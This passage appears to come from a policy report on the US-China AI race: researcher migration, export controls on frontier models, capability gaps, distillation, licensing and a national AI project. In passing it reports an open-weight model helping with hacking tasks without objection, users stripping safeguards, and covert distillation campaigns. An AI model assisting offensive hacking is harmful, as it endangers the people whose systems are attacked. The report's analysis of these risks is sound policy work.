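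A country can keep nearly nine in ten of its researchers and still help to create a serious competitor. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI.

More people leave over a longer period. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the addresses on scientists' publications to track where people who had earned American science and engineering PhDs since 1980 later worked. About 10% had left the United States within five years of graduating, and 25% within 15. Among graduates whose dissertations concerned AI, between 20% and 30% had left within 15 years.

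These rates cover all graduates, including Americans who moved abroad. Foreign nationals earned slightly over 40% of the degrees, which is about twice the share of all graduates who left within 15 years. So if everyone who left had been a foreign national, about half of the foreign graduates would have left in that time. The true proportion is lower because some who left were Americans, but it could still be well above the 13% that Sheehan and Zhuang found after six years.

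However, the AI figure may be a poor guide to the future. Anyone with a 15-year record by 2024 had graduated by 2009, before today's AI industry existed, when the field offered far fewer well-paid jobs in California. The data also cover only people who keep publishing. An AI researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing can drop out of the data, while one who becomes a professor in Seoul stays in it, so the measured share who leave is probably too high.

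Most of those who leave don't go to China. Among graduates from 2015 to 2019, about half of those who left within five years went to Asia, and 40% of those who moved to East and South Asia went to China. Those who went to China made up only about 2% of all graduates. The United States also keeps some of the benefit when people leave. Shvadron and colleagues found that American-owned patents accounted for 70% of the patent citations to the work these scientists did before leaving and 50% of the citations to their later work. The new home country's share rose from 2% to 10%. Patents are a rough measure for AI, though, because laboratories keep many of their training methods secret rather than patenting them.

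### Whether new researchers keep arriving

Departures matter less than arrivals in a field that is growing this fast. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about 2.3% of the group left each year, and at that rate departures alone would take 30 years to halve it. But the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States grew about 2.75-fold between 2019 and 2025. If 65 of 100 researchers in the United States today were educated abroad, and nobody else arrives for six years, about 57 of the 65 would remain after 13% leave. To match the earlier growth and reach 275 researchers, the United States would then need 218 with American first degrees, more than six times the 35 it started with. American universities could replace the eight who left, but they could not easily expand fast enough to make up for the missing arrivals.

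The evidence on arrivals is less reassuring than the evidence on departures. In 2019, 56% of the NeurIPS authors with first degrees from Chinese universities studied or worked at American institutions. By 2025, only 21% worked in the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That figure is too high even for 2019.

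If the samples are representative, the number of Chinese-origin authors at American institutions rose from about 800 in 2019 to about 3,100 in 2025 despite the falling share, because the overall group grew. Researchers kept moving from China to the United States, but more slowly relative to China's output of graduates.

Visa rules explain why so many come as students. A company that wants to hire someone directly from abroad usually needs an H-1B, a work visa for skilled staff. The government caps new H-1Bs for companies at 85,000 a year and, as Fry and Glennon explain, allocates them by lottery when demand exceeds supply. Student visas have no cap. After graduating, scientists and engineers can work for up to three years on their student status and enter the lottery each year. In the lottery for the 2022 fiscal year, 42% of entries succeeded. At those odds, about one in five graduates who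 entered three times would never win.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. Officials later clarified that most graduates who switch from a student visa inside the United States were exempt, so the main route into the laboratories stayed open. The fee is also small for companies that pay leading AI scientists like elite athletes, a comparison Fry and Glennon make, but universities and young companies would find it much harder to afford.

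If American universities hire fewer foreign professors or admit fewer foreign students, the labs could have fewer researchers to recruit, though they may not notice the effect for five years or more. Fry and Glennon found that 53% of immigrant PhD students had an immigrant adviser, compared with 33% of American students. Professors who know a foreign university can judge its graduates, and their contacts in industry lead to internships and then jobs.

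The labs' visa filings can't yet show whether this is happening. An employer has to file a labour condition application before it can sponsor an H-1B worker, and the Labor Department publishes the job title and salary but not the worker's nationality. One application may cover several posts, or a current employee who is moving to another city. Graduates still on student status don't appear in the filings. If a lab files more applications in 2026, it could therefore be recruiting more foreigners or only filing for people it already employs.

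Uncertainty may discourage ordinary engineers more than stars. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile (*The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, 2026). Li thinks "the tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people pass on by working together, will then stop moving. This is a forecast, but it fits how engineers pass on skills such as diagnosing a failed training run.

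### How deemed exports work

The deemed-export rule can limit what foreign researchers work on after they arrive, because it treats giving them controlled technology as exporting it. The rule, as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, considers the export to be made to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". A researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

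Chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see which files and how the employer screens staff and keeps records. If someone needs access to controlled technology and no exception applies, the employer seeks a licence for that person and must keep them away from the work until the licence arrives. Just Security notes that exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals. US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to access technical data on weapons.

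It is less clear how the rule applies to an AI model. An engineer who can copy the model's weights (its parameters) has the technology itself, while a customer who types a question receives only an answer. For years the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, and its rules cover source code that people can read but not software in the form that computers run. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat ordinary use of a model as a release of its technology, but accepts that access to the weights probably is one. On that reading, the government has a stronger case for restricting a laboratory's engineers than for restricting its customers.

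A model's answers can also be controlled technology. Testers at a laboratory may ask an unreleased model for help with a biological weapon to find out whether its safeguards work. If the answer contains controlled information and the tester is a foreign national, the test could count as an export.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying this reasoning to two whole models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

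The government could move this quickly because it used an "is informed" letter. According to the legal site Lawfare, such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

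Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would obey the order but disagreed with it. The company said the government had described one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this method had found minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

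The administration gave a different account. Its concern began with a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed on the finding that Fable 5 could help with cyberattacks, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the flaw was, but neither side accused a foreign employee of anything. Foreign staff lost access because the government chose to act through export law, under which access depends on nationality.

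Other laboratories saw that the government could use the same tool on them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leading in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI, citing The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Just Security, also citing The Information, says that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in early June.

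The government eased the restriction on staff before it lifted the rest. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but he kept the restriction on Fable 5. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. On 30 June, after a review, the department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

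Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. The order showed that the US government can cut off a lab's foreign employees from its best models in an evening. It is a poor test of what a lasting ban would do, because people rarely resign or emigrate over a two-week dispute that their employer is trying to settle. The early exemption for staff suggests that officials did not regard them as the main danger, or that officials saw the harm in keeping them out. The legal question remains open, and the settlement does not prevent the government from sending a similar letter about a future model.

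### Vetting and exclusion

Governments have good reasons to care who works on frontier models, because someone who copied a model's weights could give another country the result of an enormous training run without the chips needed to repeat it. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, after a recording device turned up in an executive meeting room (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company*). The employee has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign of access to model weights. Even with a conviction, one case can't show how common spying is or whether foreign nationals do more of it than Americans. The case does show a weakness in any plan that covers only Chinese staff.

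Just Security proposes matching the checks on each employee to the damage that person could do. Most employees would need only a legal status check and a search of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also face questions about travel, money and continuing contacts abroad. The few who can copy weights or turn off safeguards would undergo something close to a government security clearance investigation, with monitoring afterwards. The laboratories would also record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

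Companies can't easily do this vetting alone. California law lets job applicants see many of the background reports that outside investigators write about them, and a counter-intelligence report is much less useful if the suspect can read it. Under a presidential memorandum from early June 2026, the government may offer AI companies help with vetting. Officials could then keep the sensitive findings and send the laboratory only a recommendation. This would make vetting more practical, but it would also give the state discreet influence over whom private companies employ.

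Many foreign-born staff are already citizens or permanent residents, so the usual objection to excluding foreign nationals, that the laboratories would empty, is probably exaggerated. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and, as with US-based authors at NeurIPS, 65% of them took their first degree abroad. If half of those 650 have American citizenship or permanent residence, a ban would remove the other 325. If only a fifth do, it would remove 520. Chinese-origin researchers make up about 36% of those NeurIPS authors, so a ban on Chinese nationals alone would remove 180 people under the first assumption and 288 under the second.

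Losing a third of its researchers could still stop a laboratory's most important projects for months, particularly if the only people who understood a critical system were among them. The loss would also fall heavily on recent graduates. Per-country limits on green cards make Indian and Chinese applicants wait longest for permanent residence, and those two countries supply the most foreign AI PhDs.

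Excluding foreign researchers would also encourage the dispersion its supporters want to prevent. Chinese recruitment programmes already seek out foreign-trained scientists, and Europe and Canada would welcome them too. While China can order its own specialists not to travel, the United States has no general power to keep a foreign engineer in the country. A researcher barred from an American model could therefore usually go and build one elsewhere.

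## Whether more compute and talent gives a lasting lead

In early December 2026, American companies held the top ten places in Artificial Analysis's widely used ranking of AI models, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth. It scored 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, only three points behind Claude Fable 5. National shares of compute can't have changed nearly as much in five months, so compute alone doesn't explain the wider gap.

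### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones are fairly steady. An American model has led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, since 2023, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on. In a later test, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

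Estimates based on scores vary much more. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yet in December, MiniMax-M4 scored 47 points, 28% below Fable 5.2's 65.

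A percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. If two models score 97 and 94 on an easy test, the gap is 3%, even though the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder index on 27 October. Huxiu reports that tests with unpublished questions or answers now make up 60% of it, up from 45%, and that four complex tasks for AI agents make up 55%. On the new test of autonomous research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Models trained towards public tests would also lose points on the new index.

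The gap on the new index then grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks, which the change of test can't explain. Release dates might explain some of the growth. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models in November, while several Chinese developers had reportedly postponed theirs until January, according to 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, a review of MiniMax-M4.

Estimates of the lag in months also depend on release dates. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that progress arrives in steps, so an analyst has to choose which American model to match with each Chinese one or fit smooth curves to both. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached 145 points in September 2025, about five months after OpenAI's o3 had passed that level. The next models from Moonshot and DeepSeek scored no higher, so the lag had grown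 to eight months by the end of December.

All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. If the best American model is ready five months before release and the best Chinese model two months before, the real gap is three months longer than the public one. Chinese developers usually compete by releasing their best work quickly, so public scores probably understate the American lead, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

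### Compute, efficiency and copying

Chinese developers mostly blame a lack of compute. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said their access to it is limited. MiniMax subtitled its M4 announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints".

The design of M4 supports these complaints, since a company is unlikely to redesign its model around a shortage that doesn't exist, even if it might exaggerate one to investors or officials. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its better attempts, used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. 有机大橘子 reports that MiniMax has seen no sign of the gains levelling off and wants to raise the proportion to half. The company cut the working memory that M4 needs for each conversation to a quarter of its predecessor's, and stores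 the memory for long documents on solid-state drives so that it can use a mix of chips.

The shortage matters less for any single training run. Anthropic reportedly thinks people overestimate how much compute frontier models need, and says most of its Claude training runs in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Fifty thousand H100s, running at a third of their peak speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, could do 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. Tencent's lease in South-East Asia covers twice as many chips. RAND similarly says that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than individual runs.

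Until late 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models didn't grow steadily, even as American companies outspent Chinese ones, so compute can't be the whole explanation. Efficiency may be one reason. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese laboratories focus their research on efficiency largely out of necessity. M4, for example, has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them for each token.

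But American laboratories can make the same savings. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis' tests, about a third as much as Claude Fable 5. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives a cost of $1.74 for MiniMax's model. These are prices to customers, which include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to efficiency. Still, they suggest that any cost advantage China had was temporary.

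Copying is a more specific explanation for China's progress. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer learn from worked examples of good reasoning without running the experiments that produced them. Chan says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all documented large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Most of the evidence of copying comes from the companies, which would gain from rules against it, but all three reported the same pattern.

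Distillation should leave a model weaker at tasks where its teacher gives few useful answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a result consistent with this. In a joint British and American government test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at breaking into software, a task for which American companies restrict their models' help. The test doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled those models, because offensive hacking may need more reinforcement learning than the company could afford.

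Methods also spread without anyone copying a model's answers. The AI Futures Project notes that rivals can learn a lot from published papers, documents released with new models, and researchers they hire away. This helps both countries, but the follower more, since the leader has paid for more of the failed experiments.

It isn't yet clear how much each explanation contributes. Huxiu reports that American labs have begun protecting their outputs against distillation at the same time as Washington has tightened access to chips. If the gap keeps growing in 2027, either change could be the cause.

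### A simple model of the lag

Suppose the leader uses all its compute, *C*, to reach some capability today. If better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years it takes *C*/*gᵗ*. A follower with *C*/*R* can reach the same capability when *gᵗ* = *R*, which gives

*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

Epoch AI's customs estimate puts the United States at 72% of the world's compute and China at 10%, so *R* = 7.2. With *g* = 3, the lag is ln 7.2 / ln 3 = 1.97 / 1.10 = 1.8 years.

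The value of *g* is an assumption. Falling prices for running models are a poor guide to it, because cheaper chips and competition also lower those prices. Epoch AI's figures on training allow a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, and scored 11 points higher. A sixfold reduction in two years is about 2.5-fold a year, and the higher score suggests that the true rate was higher. But comparing a single pair of models can be very misleading. DeepSeek's V3.1 matched xAI's Grok 3 six months later with 1/97 of the compute, which would imply a *g* of more than 9,000. Most of that difference must come from how the two companies trained their models.

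The table gives the lag in years for several values of *R* and *g*. The company ratios are estimates by the Center for Technology & Statecraft for the end of 2026, as reported by Huxiu.

| Leader and follower | *R* | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and ByteDance's Seed team | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| United States and China | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | 36 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

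Most of these lags are much longer than the six to eight months that testers have measured. The main reason is that the formula keeps the follower's compute fixed while it waits. If the follower's compute grows *h*-fold a year, the lag becomes

*t* = ln(*R*) / (ln(*g*) + ln(*h*)).

If China's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, and *g* is 3, the lag is 1.97 / (1.10 + 1.19) = 0.86 years, or about ten months, which is close to the measured lag. For DeepSeek, the formula gives 19 months, but CAISI found eight. Copying could account for some of that difference. Another likely reason is that DeepSeek uses a smaller share of its compute to serve customers than OpenAI does, so the ratio between their research budgets is smaller than 36.

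The model also treats each country as one laboratory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the compute then in operation. That is nearly as much as all of China had, using the median estimate of smuggled chips, but China's compute is also divided among many companies.

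The largest laboratories' share of the world's compute can grow even if national shares stay the same. OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and that share grows by a third each year, it will reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

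The model is also too optimistic about the follower in other ways. It assumes that new methods reach both sides at once, but a method kept secret for six months can add up to six months to the lag. It also ignores the memory and network limits of Chinese chips.

### A lasting lead and spreading capabilities

In the model, a lead at the frontier can last indefinitely even though every capability eventually spreads. If *R*, *g* and *h* stay constant, China remains ten months behind the United States, so Chinese models would match the January 2027 capabilities of American models by November of that year. A country with 1% of the world's compute, or 1/72 of the American total, would match them by the end of 2028.

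Anthropic says that tighter controls could secure a commanding American lead, while Stanford HAI wrote in early 2026 that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". These claims are easier to reconcile if we consider what a lead is for. A lead of several months is valuable to a company that wants to find software flaws before anyone else can exploit them, but it does little to keep a dangerous ability from other countries, because it only delays when they get it.

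Open-weight models shorten that delay for anyone who can't train a frontier model but has the hardware to run one. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on 35 H100s. Most individuals couldn't afford that many, but a university or medium-sized company could. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. By that measure, a country with almost no frontier compute could use models four months behind the best, though it was still years behind in building its own.

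Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, if it has any. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without objecting.

Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. A country can therefore lead in both chips and models while its own companies build products on a rival's models.

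This route depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks these companies have already begun to make money from the users they gained. 有机大橘子 ranks MiniMax-M4 joint first among open models, but Artificial Analysis listed it as proprietary at its release, so its status is somewhat unclear. If Chinese developers keep their best models closed, the delay for everyone else will grow.

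### If AI does the research

More authors at leading AI conferences work in China than in the United States. That advantage would matter much less if AI systems could do the researchers' work, because a laboratory could then add researchers by adding chips. The country with seven times the compute could run seven times as many artificial researchers. If they also designed better models, which then became better researchers, the lead could grow without limit. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of loop in 1965, and Huxiu's article argues that it has begun in California.

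There is evidence that AI development is being automated. The share of Anthropic's model-development tasks that Claude leads under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Huxiu. At OpenAI, each researcher's AI agents did half a working day's work per day in May and 5.7 working days' work per day in October. On the pre-training and post-training teams, they did eight working days' work per day in October.

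The number of experiments has grown much less than the time agents spend working. In the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter at OpenAI ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025, even though agents were working 11 times as long as in May. The baselines differ, and a count of experiments misses the code agents write and the results they analyse. But the figures fit the AI Futures Project's view that extra researchers give diminishing returns when experiments need chips. Including the researcher's own work, the labour available rose 4.5-fold, from 1.5 days to 6.7. On the project's earlier estimate of how research speeds up with more staff, that increase would roughly double the pace of research, under the generous assumption that an agent's day is worth as much as a person's.

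Limited automation also makes some people more valuable. Someone still has to decide which questions to use scarce chips on and notice when an agent's result is wrong. A researcher who is good at this can now direct several AI assistants, so losing that person sets a laboratory back more than it did in 2024. Average researchers may become less scarce while the few hundred best become scarcer. China's advantage in numbers is clearest among average researchers.

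American laboratories also seem to have AI models that are better at doing research. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the autonomous-research test, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Astra is a flagship and Flash was built to be fast and cheap, but most of the other open models scored below 10%. Laboratories that keep their best models in-house can use them for research months before a rival sees the models' outputs.

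Automating research would lengthen the American lead if the laboratories kept the resulting methods secret for long. If the methods leak as quickly as they do now, faster research helps both sides. Doubling the pace of research would turn a threefold annual saving in compute into a ninefold one, and China's lag behind the United States, by the basic formula, would fall from 1.8 years to 0.9.

A shorter lag in months could still leave China as far behind in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best American models gained about 14 points a year on its index after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that pace, closing the eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 would take seven months, but the measured lag was only four. The timing of releases may explain some of the difference, but so would faster progress at the frontier. If progress did speed up, a model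 four months behind in 2026 is as far behind in ability as one seven months behind was in 2025.

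## What the evidence implies for nationally controlled AI

A common argument against nationally controlled AI runs as follows:

1. A nation can control frontier AI only if it has a monopoly on the inputs.
2. No nation has a monopoly on the inputs.
3. So no nation can control frontier AI.

The evidence on chips and researchers supports the claim that no country has a monopoly on either. American companies design nearly all AI chips but depend on Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean suppliers, and China has chips of its own and a very large research workforce. The lack of a monopoly rules out national control only if control requires one, and that depends on what a state wants to do. The US government doesn't need to own Taiwan's factories to make a company in San Francisco delay a release, but it would need something close to a monopoly to stop every other country from building a frontier model.

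### Building a model and preventing others from building one

Suppose a frontier project needs an amount of compute *m*, the world has *W*, and a state controls a share *s* of it. The state can build a frontier model if

*sW* ≥ *m*,

but it can be sure that nobody else will build one only if

(1 − *s*)*W* < *m*.

The world has about 44 million H100-equivalents. If a project needs 100,000, as in the trillion-parameter example at the start, a state can carry it out with 0.2% of the world's compute but must hold more than 99.8% to leave every rival with too little. If a project needs 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, those shares are 4% and 96%. The United States has 72%, which is far more than it needs for either project but far too little to rule out every rival. China's 10% is also enough for either project if it pools its chips.

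The worst case for the state that wants control is that the rest of the world combines into one project. Shutting out a single rival is easier, partly because the compute requirement keeps growing. If the requirement starts at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's compute has, a country with 4.4 million and no new chips would fall below it in about ten months. Adding chips at China's domestic rate of about 1.1 million a year would extend that to about a year. These estimates assume that the rival doesn't smuggle chips or rent compute. A rival that fell behind the frontier would still reach today's best abilities later.

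### Government licensing of private laboratories

The United States has moved towards licensing without passing a law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing".

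Officials completed the access framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and employees have limited access to it. Developers' own researchers increasingly use new models in their work, so if the limit applies to them, a review could slow their research as well as the release.

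The government had begun to influence releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because officials had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI had the go-ahead for a broad release by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the arrangement to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access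 to frontier AI models* (2026).

The official is technically right, because a licence makes an otherwise illegal act legal, and nobody has identified a law that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 on schedule. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully impose compulsory licensing without relying on a statute, and that the June order relies on none. But a company that expects an export-control order if it refuses has much the same reason to wait as one that needs a licence. The delayed launch is good evidence that this pressure works, but a single case does little to show that a lasting system exists.

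The secrecy makes the system hard to assess. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it reached in September with a non-profit that had sued for them. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that it is still unclear, among other basic matters, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner worries most about favouritism, because officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that they have done either, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

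Not all companies object to the principle. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, though he also wanted protection against political favouritism. Six companies later signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is voluntary, and an auditor hired by a company has less power over that company than an official who can stop a launch.

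A government can therefore impose licensing without controlling any particular share of the world's chips, as long as it has legal authority over the developers, or can credibly threaten them, and has enough skilled officials to judge a model within weeks. American companies held the top ten places in the December ranking of models, so the US government can regulate the most important developers without any foreign government's consent. However, it may need foreign staff if too few Americans have the necessary skills and clearances.

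Trump's AI framework can't reach everyone because it excludes open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser, as saying it "was never going to be the right tool" for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, such as making American companies that host them liable for security breaches. For now, if Washington blocked an American model, customers could switch to an open Chinese one that is some months behind.

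RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. This seems exaggerated for short delays. OpenAI waited about 12 days for its go-ahead, and even a 30-day review would use up only about a seventh of the average seven-month American lead. The warning is more convincing if reviews become open-ended or if companies start avoiding research that might trigger one.

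### A state-run American project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The programme would give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and would give the goods they need the highest defence priority. But the proposal was closer to a large defence procurement programme than to nationalisation.

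Aschenbrenner's design also keeps the companies involved. He expects the leading laboratories to agree, under pressure, to merge their efforts, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. Congress would pay for the chips and electricity, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He compares the government's relationship with the laboratories to the Pentagon's relationship with companies such as Boeing.

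Governments have well-established ways to direct companies without owning them. Bostrom lists several from the defence industry: the government is often the only large customer, places its own staff in factories, controls what foreigners may see, and can use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. These powers would let a project obtain chips from private owners, though the owners would probably sue if it took a large share of the chips from paying customers.

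The United States has enough chips for such a project. About 32 million H100-equivalents are located there, so a project that took one in seven would have as much compute as all of China. Buying that many new chips would also be affordable. Matching China's 4.4 million H100-equivalents would take 1.76 million B300s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $70 billion, plus buildings and power. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4% of American output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today.

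Keeping the project secure is harder. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists over a year. It found that American data centres depend on Chinese parts in their electrical systems, and that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers. These controllers work even when the server is off, so anyone who tampered with them could spy on the servers or damage them. Moving production of these parts to the United States or its allies would take years.

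Packaging is another weakness, but judging by Harris and Harris's own figures, one project could probably manage. They estimate that Intel could package about 3.6 million H100s a year, much of it in North America. That is probably too high, because they assume 60 chips per packaging wafer, the same as for bare processors, even though the base under each processor also has to hold its memory. Half as many would still be 1.8 million a year, about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The project would also need foreign high-bandwidth memory, which they leave out of the estimate. Harris and Harris also say that if superintelligence were only about two years away, the country probably already had enough chips to train it.

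Harris and Harris quote an anonymous senior researcher at a leading laboratory who said the foreign-born share of staff was "well over 50%" and that many employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the data on PhD graduates and conference authors. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of the people who built and maintain Anthropic's Mythos models are foreign nationals, so a project that admitted only citizens would lose people it needs. Harris and Harris instead recommend better background checks and wider use of an existing scheme that lets national laboratories employ foreigners. They believe many researchers would accept isolation and surveillance because they regard the work as a calling, but the AI Futures Project expects many to quit. Nobody has tested how researchers at a frontier laboratory would respond, and the answer may depend on whether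 a rival laboratory can still hire them.

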